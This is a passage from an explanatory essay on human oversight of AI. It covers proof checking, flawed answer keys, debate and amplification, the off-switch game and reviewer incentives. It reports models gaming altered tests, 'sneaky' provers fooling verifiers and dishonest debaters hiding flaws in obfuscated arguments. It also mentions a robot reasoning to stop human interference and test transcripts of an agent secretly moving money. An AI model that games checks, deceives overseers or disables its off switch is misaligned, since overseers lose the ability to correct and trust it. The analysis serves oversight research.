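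Having two formal proofs offers some protection against a misstatement, because the conjecture is true if either company's formal statement is faithful to it. This protection is weaker than it would be with unrelated authors, because different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. A specialist could add to it by reading only the definitions and the final statement of one version.

#### Yang–Mills theory

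People did the most checking on the third result. OpenAI's AI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Before releasing the material, the company had a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examine it.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for them was whether it proved the theorem that had been announced. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described comparing the definitions with those physicists and mathematicians normally use. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then wrote its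 own stronger tests, which the submission passed. The experts also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

The five had to know what would count as Yang–Mills theory, but they did not have to find the proof or verify its steps. Their work still took about a month for a single result. Meanwhile, OpenAI had sent more material, which the committee released unassessed on November 25 with a list of the problems it already knew of.

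### When the human answer key is wrong

In mathematics, people could rely on the proof assistant's kernel to check a proof. In most other fields, the standard check is to compare the system's answer with an expert's. But the expert's answer can be wrong, as reference diagnoses in medicine can be.

In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right. Several of its answers were at first counted as wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

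Suppose a model gets 2% of questions wrong and the answer key is wrong on 6%, with the errors independent. They will disagree on about 8% of questions, and the key will be wrong in roughly three quarters of those. Developers who train the model on this key will penalise it for correct answers in those cases.

A disagreement is still useful because it marks a calculation worth repeating. But if experts re-examine only the disagreements, they will miss every question on which the model and the answer key made the same mistake, and the corrected score will be slightly too high. These calculations had definite answers, so a physicist who was shown the disputed step could settle who was right, but a wrong diagnosis in a set of medical records may leave nothing to recalculate.

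### Partial checkers

Outside mathematics, most checkers test only part of what people want from an answer.

Software tests run a program on selected inputs and compare the output with the expected results. They are easy to run and objective, but they can miss rare failures. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests, and catching the failure with 95% probability takes about 3,000. Tests are also vulnerable to the training problem described above. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the task description, so a program could pass only by violating its instructions. Leading models of the time often produced such programs, and more capable models generally did so more often. Tests hidden from the model are harder to exploit in this way.

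The result of an experiment doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument for a hypothesis is. Results are noisy, though, and at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 5% of false hypotheses still test positive. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of real effects. If one in ten of the hypotheses tested is true, a positive result is 64% likely to be right. If an AI supplies so many extra hypotheses that only one in 100 is true, the figure falls to 14%. A second positive result from an independent repetition raises it to about 72%. A laboratory that uses AI to generate ideas therefore needs to spend more on repeating experiments, unless the AI is also good at choosing which ideas to test.

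A citation lets a reader check that a source exists and supports a claim, but the source may be wrong, or the system may have left out others that contradict it. The dermatologists who saw passages that seemed to support a wrong answer were more inclined to accept it. Citations work best for narrow factual claims that one document can settle.

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, in a "helpful" role, or wrong ones that would fool it, in a "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. Over successive rounds,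 the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the researchers had not trained the larger model on human judgments.

However, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge. Training only for right answers had made solutions less readable, but training for readability reduced accuracy, so a developer who wants checkable work may have to accept a somewhat less accurate model. The method also needed problems with known answers to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones.

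Later work has tried to do without known final answers. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on experts' grades for written proofs, then rewarded a second model for proofs that the verifier scored highly. A verifier might give a proof the right grade but invent its faults, so they also checked whether the faults it reported were real. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult competition for university students. Such a verifier can check proofs written in ordinary prose, which Lean can't, but it lacks the guarantee that Lean's kernel provides and may miss the same errors as the model it grades.

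### Work that has no cheap check

The main objection to relying on checkers is that they don't exist for the decisions where oversight matters most. No proof or test suite can show whether a research programme is worth five years of work, or whether a law will do more good than harm over twenty years.

Even in mathematics, Lean's kernel checks only whether a theorem follows from the axioms. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and Lean cannot rank them by importance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* judges the fluid-flow result less interesting than the version without the added force, and that judgment is a matter of taste that comes from knowing the field.

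Apart from the cost, measuring a checker's false acceptance rate requires finding out which accepted answers were wrong. For strategies and many forecasts, the outcome may come too late or never become clear. A panel that approves strategic plans might have a false acceptance rate of 5% or 50%, and we might not be able to tell which, though the earlier example shows how much the difference matters.

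A long-term plan may be hardly any easier to judge than to make, unlike a proof, which is usually easier to check than to find. Judging the plan means predicting its consequences, and that is most of the work of making it. This may weaken the argument that people can check such plans because they often judge work they could not have done, as when a funding panel chooses between research proposals.

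A more promising reply is that people can check parts of a large plan, such as a budget, a legal claim or a piece of code. But how far these checks support a judgment of the whole plan depends on whether people can check its decisive parts.

Overseers can also ask for early predictions, such as what the first experiments in a recommended line of research should show within three months. A hundred such predictions would give the system a track record, but skill at three-month forecasts may not carry over to twenty-year ones. A harmful plan can also go well at first, so early success would be weak evidence in the cases that worry people most. Testing a system on past decisions avoids the wait, but its training data may already include the outcomes.

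If no check is available, an overseer can still reduce the damage from accepting a bad answer. A government can try a policy in one region before adopting it everywhere, and a company can prefer an option it could later reverse. These precautions take time and don't improve the judgment itself, and some decisions can't be tried on a small scale or undone.

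## Splitting a question into parts that people can judge

People may be able to judge the parts of a plan or an argument even when nobody can judge the whole. In decomposition, the system splits the question behind a flagged answer into smaller ones until a person or a checker can settle each, and then combines the results. The accuracy of the combined answer replaces *h* in the accuracy formula. People could therefore still help a system that outperforms them on the whole question, provided they judge the parts reliably and the parts together settle the question.

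In 2018, researchers at OpenAI published two versions of this idea, called iterated amplification and debate. They intended both for training models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed that a person answer hard questions with help from several copies of the model in training, and that the model then learn from the result. One of their examples is a hundred-page design document and the question of what the largest risks in carrying it out would be. The process might go like this:

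1. A person who has not read the whole document thinks of narrower questions that would help, such as which components are new and what would happen if one of them failed.
2. Copies of the model answer these questions.
3. The person combines their answers into a reply to the original question.
4. Training teaches the model to give that reply directly, without the narrower questions.
5. The person starts again with the improved model, which can now answer harder questions.

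At first the model's answers are useless, so the person in effect works alone. The model learns to copy simple replies, and later the person mostly coordinates. If every question splits into ten, four levels of splitting produce 10,000 small questions, far more than anyone could work through for a single answer.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues note that these experiments therefore give no information about whether people can split up interesting real problems.

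The finished model also answers in one step and may reach its answer quite differently from the person who trained it. An overseer who receives a doubtful answer therefore has no list of parts to inspect.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides which one won. Each system chooses which part of the other's argument to attack, so the person has to judge only the point where the dispute ends.

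*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large change to some software, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which calls on a library of existing code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. A person can settle that by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the change.

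If each claim splits into ten and the debate goes six rounds deep, the full argument has a million claims at the bottom, but the judge looks at only one. This shortcut depends entirely on the opponent's ability to find a false claim.

Experiments with simple forms of debate have had mixed results. According to the literature review by Shi and colleagues, debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not. The lay judges in the study by Carro and colleagues lacked knowledge that the debaters had, and they became more accurate after watching Claude Opus 4.5 debate.

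### How errors add up

Splitting a question makes each judgment easier but increases the number of judgments that can go wrong. If an answer depends on 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, all of them are right only 37% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent attempts at each step raises the accuracy per step to 99.97% and the chance that all 100 are right to 97%.

| Steps | 99% per attempt, one attempt | 99%, majority of three | 90% per attempt, one attempt | 90%, majority of three |
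|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.7% | 35% | 75% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% | below 0.01% | 6% |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 74% | about 0 | about 0 |

Human reviewers are often less accurate than any of the rates in these columns. The individual fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues were right about 75% of the time. If answering a question required judging ten parts of that difficulty correctly, such reviewers would succeed about 6% of the time.

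The figures for majorities also hold only if errors are independent. If the model always fails on the same 1% of steps, voting leaves the chance of getting all 100 steps right at 37%.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much repetition can improve reliability when errors are nearly independent. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, usually failed with more than about six disks.

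Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. Every move the system chose was right.

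If a single reply is right with probability *p* and the wrong replies all agree with each other, which is the worst case, then requiring a lead of *k* votes makes a step right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)*ᵏ*)

At *p* = 99.9%, roughly the small model's accuracy, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. At *p* = 99%, a lead of four would give a 98.9% chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks of this kind need few extra votes per step.

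The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to split the task. Each step depended only on the current position and had one right answer, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it never got the same step wrong both times.

Even here, some errors tended to recur. When the researchers accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than chance would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Questions that a model flags as doubtful are likely to contain more such steps. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the puzzle as a successful case of error correction but excludes debate in general from its model, because debate messages can be confident and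 persuasive but wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

The arithmetic above also makes it harder to judge an argument part by part. If each of 100 steps looks 99% likely to be right, a reader may not object to any of them, even though the argument is more likely than not to contain an error.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this by splitting an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one, even if everyone knows there is one. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Such arguments had already appeared in debate experiments.

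Their example is a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which one to attack. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten again, and after a few rounds the debate has almost certainly reached a range with no factor in it. The judge checks the final claim, finds it true, and declares the dishonest debater the winner.

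In this example the judge could run the quick test. There may be no such test for a question about a research programme or a company's strategy, and an argument with 100 good steps would look the same to the judge as one with a single hidden flaw. The problem affects amplification too, because the person combining the answers can't tell which of them to doubt.

Writing out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any step would avoid the problem, as Brown-Cohen and Irving showed in earlier work. For the software change, that means documenting how and why every line works, which loses most of the saving that made debate attractive.

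### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. The debate continues on that part, and at the end a person judges the last claim. The prover earns points in proportion to the errors it correctly predicts.

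Suppose a dishonest prover makes an obfuscated argument with 100 parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can defeat the argument by admitting uncertainty. It says that the original claim is false and that each part has a 99% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator is off by only one percentage point and the prover gets almost no reward.

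The protocol also has to protect an honest prover from an estimator that gives low probabilities to true claims. If the estimator keeps doing this, the human judgment eventually exposes it. If it changes its estimates partway, they become inconsistent, and the prover can earn points by predicting the inconsistency. Rewards grow from round to round so that catching the estimator late makes up for earlier losses.

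This protection fails for long chains of reasoning. If a correct proof has 100 steps, a dishonest estimator can again say that one step must be false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the honest prover earns as little as the dishonest one did.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if changing the probability of every part by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. Arguments with a lower ρ are easier to judge in parts. A chain of 100 steps has ρ = 100. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is only 4.

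The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument, which makes the system less useful but doesn't lead people to accept something false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical parts to the proof checker Lean and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. This division seems sensible, but many plans are closer to proofs than to surveys of evidence, because they fail if any one of several assumptions fails. A plan with fallbacks would be safer and easier to judge by debate.

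The guarantee has other conditions. The prover must be able to answer every part of its own argument. Training has to reach the equilibrium the theory describes, and even then the right side wins only on average over many questions. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with every additional part, so each round can have only a few parts. Finally, the theory assumes that human judgment on the smallest claims is correct, so any mistaken belief people share about those claims will carry through to the answer. An earlier version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error.

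### How many human judgments a debate needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, simpler protocol by the same three researchers and one of the original authors. The prover splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Otherwise it picks a part at random, using odds calculated from the argument's structure.

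Suppose the prover has to show that a majority of 99 published papers support a claim, and says that 66 do. If fewer than half really do, at least 17 of the 66 do not support it, so checking one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie. The protocol does not allow the prover to rely on a count of only 50, because a single mistake would overturn the majority and the opponent might have to check all 50 papers to find it.

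When a debate goes several levels deep, the chance of catching a false claim is the product of the chances at each level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching it. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgment, raise that chance to 95%. If each claim splits into 99 parts, the complete argument would have about 970,000 claims at the bottom level.

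Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to tell true parts from false ones is to ask for a judgment on them. In the case just described, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 judgments. For a single chain of 100 steps it takes at least 90, so debate saves very few judgments compared with checking every step. The limit does not apply when the opponent has another way to spot the flaw, as a good code reviewer often does.

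Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. But both papers consist of theorems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training language models with their protocol to future work, and the debate experiments that Li and colleagues cite date from 2023 and 2024, before either protocol existed. Honest debaters can also do harm that these theorems do not cover. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that they may still reveal private information in the transcript.

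### When people answered the uncertain parts

Two of the routing studies described earlier also tested decomposition with human reviewers. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answer them and state its confidence in each answer. Subtasks below 80% confidence went to a pool of 59 people. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

Compared with unaided reviewers, the method raised accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search, 25 points on questions about long stories and 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. The table shows how many right answers these and the other published percentages imply for the 122 low-confidence test questions.

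| Type of question | Questions | Majority of unaided reviewers | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to search for | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Puzzles and other reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 |
| Suspicious transcripts | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 |

Each gain is only two to four questions, so any one of them could easily be luck. People contributed almost nothing to the gain on long stories, because they received only 0.5% of those subtasks, and the method only matched the model's own score on the stories. The factual questions are the best evidence for decomposition. People answered nearly half of those subtasks, and the combined answers were right on 11 questions, compared with six for the model alone. These questions split naturally into separate look-ups, such as finding two dates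 and then a person who fits both.

On the suspicious transcripts, the model split up the wrong question. In one, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all itself. Reviewers could have answered every subtask correctly without learning anything that helped them reach the right verdict.

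Splitting failed on the science questions for a different reason. Most required weighing several pieces of expert knowledge together, such as a molecule's structure and how to make it, and lay reviewers had none of that knowledge. On some questions, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask, sent nothing to people and still reached a wrong answer.

Applying a threshold to each subtask can also miss uncertainty that adds up across subtasks. On average, the model answered seven subtasks per question itself, with 94% confidence. If the seven are independent and the answer needs them all, the chance that all are right is only 65%, even though each is above the 80% threshold. The model can therefore fail to flag any part of a question that it would have flagged as a whole.

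### When the model had already filled in the answers

Shi and colleagues tried to correct the first of these faults. In their version, Gemini 3 Flash stated the overall aim and explained how each subtask served it. The model tried each subtask several times, filled in an answer where most of its attempts agreed, and left the rest blank. Reviewers could change anything. The model then either split the unresolved parts further or proposed a final answer for the reviewer to approve.

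Reviewers' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. It rose by 11.5 points on the questions that Gemini got right on its own, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those that Gemini got wrong. The share of all questions that reviewers got right and Gemini got wrong therefore shrank from 13.2% to about 8%. The largest gain, more than 30 points, came on questions about when to treat groups of people differently, where Gemini was already far ahead of the reviewers.

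Most reviewers had little left to do except agree, because the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks on the cultural questions and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The subtasks it chose could also lead reviewers to its own conclusion. In a comparison of two replies to a worried writer, one subtask was to pick the reply with more empathetic and detailed validation, and the next was to pick the better reply overall. The model filled in "Option B" for both. All three assisted reviewers chose B, while all three unaided reviewers had chosen A, the reply that the user in the original conversation preferred.

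Splitting a question could even leave reviewers with a wrong answer when the model had the right one. One factual question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini answered it correctly, but the interface showed reviewers only the subtasks. The three reviewers each started from a different name that the model had filled in, and each ended with a different wrong director. One of them had seen the right name in the first round, where the model gave it 60% confidence, but later abandoned it.

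As in the study's test with candidate answers, assignment may not have been random and the assisting model had no web search. But the fall on cases the model got wrong is large and matches the fall in that test.

In both experiments, the model chose the subtasks, so a misunderstanding of the question carried over into the parts that people judged. In amplification, a person chooses the subtasks, at least at first, and a person deciding what to ask about the gardening tutor would probably have started with the link. Debate adds an opponent that gains by raising whatever the other side left out. The poor results are therefore evidence against letting a model split the questions on which people check it, and weaker evidence about amplification and debate as originally proposed.

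## What to ask of human overseers instead

Deferring to people, using more computation, checking the work and breaking the problem into parts suit different kinds of doubt, so a system needs to work out why it is unsure before choosing among them.

### Sorting doubt by its cause

If a hospital's AI system is 55% confident that an elderly patient should have a hip replacement, that figure could combine several kinds of doubt.

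| Cause of doubt | In this case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing local fact | The record does not mention whether anyone at home could help during recovery | Ask the patient |
| Unclear instruction | The referral asks for "conservative treatment", which could mean no surgery or no surgery yet | Ask the doctor who wrote it |
| Contested values | The operation would probably relieve pain but carries a small risk of death | Let the patient decide |
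| Hard but checkable question | Several implants might fit the bone | Compute the best fit, then measure it against the scan |
| Hard and uncheckable question | Nobody knows how well the patient would walk in ten years | Give a probability, and prefer options that leave room to change course |

A person should answer the first three, because only the patient or the doctor knows the answer or has the right to give it. The last two do not need a human answer, but someone has to check that the measurement tests the right thing and decide how much risk is acceptable.

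Under plain deferral, a reviewer would get the whole case and have to decide whether to operate. The reviewer would have to guess about the patient's home and what the doctor meant, and make a ten-year forecast that the system might make better.

A system can partly identify the cause of its uncertainty by checking whether different answers to a question would change its decision. If it would recommend the operation whether or not the patient had help at home, it has no reason to ask about that. It can test each reading of an unclear instruction in the same way. If more computation resolves the uncertainty, the system doesn't need to involve anyone.

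This sorting can go wrong, and none of the routing studies described earlier tested it directly. Shi and colleagues came closest. Their language model chose between human and AI answers based on the content of the question, and did slightly worse than the AI alone. A system that misunderstands a question will also misjudge why it is unsure, like the model that split a suspicious conversation into subtasks about weeds. People who receive a narrow question therefore need to know its purpose and have a way to reply that it is the wrong question.

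Decisions about values on which people disagree need a different procedure from a patient's choice about their own body. If a hospital has to choose between urgent patients and those who have waited longest, the reviewer on duty has no better claim to decide than a colleague who would choose differently. The hospital's board or the law should set a general policy. The system can then apply it and flag cases the policy does not cover.

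### Whether people know best what they want

Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about human preferences. This is true in one sense. If a woman prefers tea to coffee, her preference makes the statement "she prefers tea to coffee" true, and no other evidence could outweigh it.

But people can be wrong about what they will like. A diner can order a dish and regret it, and a system with ten years of that diner's restaurant reviews might have chosen better. The definition also doesn't help anyone judge another person's preferences. When Shi and colleagues asked reviewers which of two replies a user had preferred, the reviewers were predicting a stranger's preference, just as the model was. People also often want an outcome without knowing how to get it. For example, a patient may want to walk without pain but not know which implant would help.

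Jain and colleagues have a better argument, which does not depend on definitions. They point out that human values keep changing, and they think AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. Better models may weaken this prediction, but a model learns about people from their past choices, which are poor evidence about situations they have never faced. The argument supports asking people what they want to achieve, and asking again when circumstances change. It is a much weaker reason to ask them how to achieve it.

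### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show how the value of asking depends on the person's judgment. In the model, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The model assigns switching off a value of 0.

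Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A perfect judge would allow the action only if it was good, so asking one is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

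This equals 2 when *e* is 0.4, so asking is no longer worthwhile when the person is wrong as often as the robot would be. The accuracy formula gives the same condition. A robot with a 95% chance of being right should ask only people who are wrong less than 5% of the time.

That comparison assumes that good and bad outcomes are equally large. If the action gains 10 with probability 0.95 but loses 100 otherwise, acting at once is worth 4.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 14.5*e*, so asking is better until *e* reaches about 0.34. Someone who is wrong three times in ten can improve on a robot that is wrong once in twenty, because stopping a bad action avoids a loss of 100 and stopping a good one forgoes a gain of only 10. Choosing overseers by an accuracy score that counts every error equally would tend to leave this person out.

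Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never gains by bypassing a person who always chooses correctly, and that it loses by doing so if it has any doubt about whether the action is good. The benefit of asking falls to zero as the robot's doubt disappears. If the robot is certain and the person sometimes errs, the robot has a reason to prevent the person from interfering. This seems right in some cases. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

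In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the original paper worked out the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions, including that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. When a system is more capable than its overseers, the plans with the highest stakes may be the hardest for them to judge. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analysed a later version of the game and still found that when people are imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

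A more serious problem is that the robot relies on its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. If it puts the chance at 99% when the true figure is 60%, it will refuse to consult anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Yet asking someone who errs 10% of the time would be worth 5, compared with 2 for acting without asking. Developers therefore have good reason to build an off switch that works regardless of the robot's estimate.

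### Obedience, authority and consent

If people sometimes give bad orders, a machine that always obeys will sometimes do harm. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that treats a person's orders as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever seems best given all the orders so far. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

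In their simulations, disobedience eventually helped more when people made more mistakes. But the robot also took longer to learn what those people wanted, because their orders were weaker evidence of it.

The result depends on the robot having a good model of the person. Suppose a car's model covers speed and cost but not travel sickness. If a carsick passenger asks for a slower, more expensive route, nothing in the model could justify the order, so the car treats it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

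In both papers, a decision is judged by how well it serves the person, but a patient's right to refuse an operation does not depend on accuracy. A system that predicts with 99% accuracy what patients will agree to still does not have their agreement.

People have a right to decide their own affairs and any matters that their office or the law puts in their charge. A reviewer handling a stranger's loan application has no personal right to get it wrong, and the applicant has a strong interest in an accurate decision. Consent also requires people to understand their options. Reviewers in several of the experiments adopted wrong answers that a model had suggested, so a system could easily obtain consent by presenting the options in a leading way.

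Jain and colleagues give another reason for human control that does not depend on average accuracy. An AI might learn to sabotage the process that checks it, and people have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than dishonest machines.

### Errors that the system does not flag

All the responses to doubt start from cases the system has flagged, so they miss confident errors. These include the consistent wrong answers that made up 60% of the errors in the test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions.

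To find out how common such errors are, auditors have to check a random sample of all the answers, including those the system is sure about. If they find no errors in 300 answers, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If they find one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

This holds only if the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise half, the limit doubles to 2%. The experts who judged AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors, and at that rate the limit would be about 2.3%. If the auditors cannot recognise errors, 300 clean audits provide no evidence about the error rate.

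An organisation can estimate what share of errors its auditors catch by mixing known errors into the sample. If they catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the share is roughly 80%, and the limit becomes about 1.25%, or a little more to allow for the small number of planted errors. The estimate will be too optimistic if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, and it can't cover kinds of error that nobody knows about.

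Audits measure errors but correct very few. A system that handles 100,000 cases a month with a 1% error rate makes 1,000 errors, and an audit of 300 cases would include about three of them. The result helps people decide whether to keep using the system. It is much less useful for guarding against rare disasters, since auditors would need to check about 30,000 cases and find no errors to show that the error rate is below one in 10,000. They can audit more of the cases where errors would do the most harm, as long as they keep sampling the rest at random. They also need a new sample when the model is replaced.

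### Pausing or declining to act

When the system cannot resolve its doubt, and no person has the missing fact or the right to choose, it can decline to act. In the off-switch game, an action with a 40% chance of being good has an expected value of −2, so doing nothing is better. Declining can be right even at high confidence if a mistake would do enough harm. For example, an action that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise has an expected value of −1.

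In practice, stopping is rarely worth exactly 0. A car that stops on a motorway is in danger, and a suspect may stay in jail while a bail system waits. For each kind of task, designers need to decide beforehand what the system will do when it stops. A bank's system can hold a payment for a day, but an aircraft's autopilot has to keep flying until somebody takes over.

A pause helps most if something will happen in the meantime to settle the question. If nothing will change, it only delays the decision. In the first example, suppose that waiting a week lowers the payoff by 1 and reveals for certain whether the action is good. Waiting is then worth 5, compared with 2 for acting now.

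Passing such a case to a person improves the decision only if that person has a fact, skill or authority that bears on it. Otherwise the person only serves as someone to blame, though organisations may be tempted to involve them so that somebody has made the decision.

### Paying people to stay alert

Even a skilled reviewer may stop looking for errors that almost never occur. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that people need much more pay to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more reliable. A firm might therefore delay deploying the AI, accept occasional failures or even choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

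Suppose a careful review costs a worker $1 in effort and catches every error, and the employer pays only for right answers. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a worker who approves everything without looking is still paid for 90% of the cases. A careful review earns an extra payment only one time in ten, so the payment has to be at least $10 to make the effort worthwhile.

| AI's error rate | Minimum payment per right answer |
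|---|---|
| 10% | $10 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that more complicated schemes do not avoid the problem. Payments based on overall accuracy, random spot checks or agreement with other workers must all grow without limit as the AI's errors become rare, if pay depends only on whether the final answers are right. The proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. Heavy fines for missed errors could also keep people careful, and professional liability works somewhat like this, but few people would want a job in which one rare oversight could ruin them.

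Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. In 5% of cases, for example, the employer could replace the AI's answer with a known wrong one and pay a $20 bonus to a worker who corrects it. A careful review then earns an extra $1 on average, however rare the AI's own errors are. Workers must not be able to tell which errors are planted, and the employer must keep planted errors from affecting real patients or customers. The employer could also use the planted errors to measure how many errors auditors recognise.

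This gives people a reason to look for errors but not the ability to find them. The theory assumes that a reviewer who makes a full effort catches every error, and that assumption fails when the AI's mistakes are beyond the reviewer's understanding. That may be why bonuses made little difference to the fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues, or to the lay people who researched GPT-4's answers.

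Wharton recommends that people decide when to trust the AI instead of checking everything, and that firms choose systems with predictable strengths and weaknesses. Managers also have to watch for a drop in their own effort. The literature review in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mentions a model in which managers put less work into their own forecasts once they have a prediction machine.

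### Losing the skill to review

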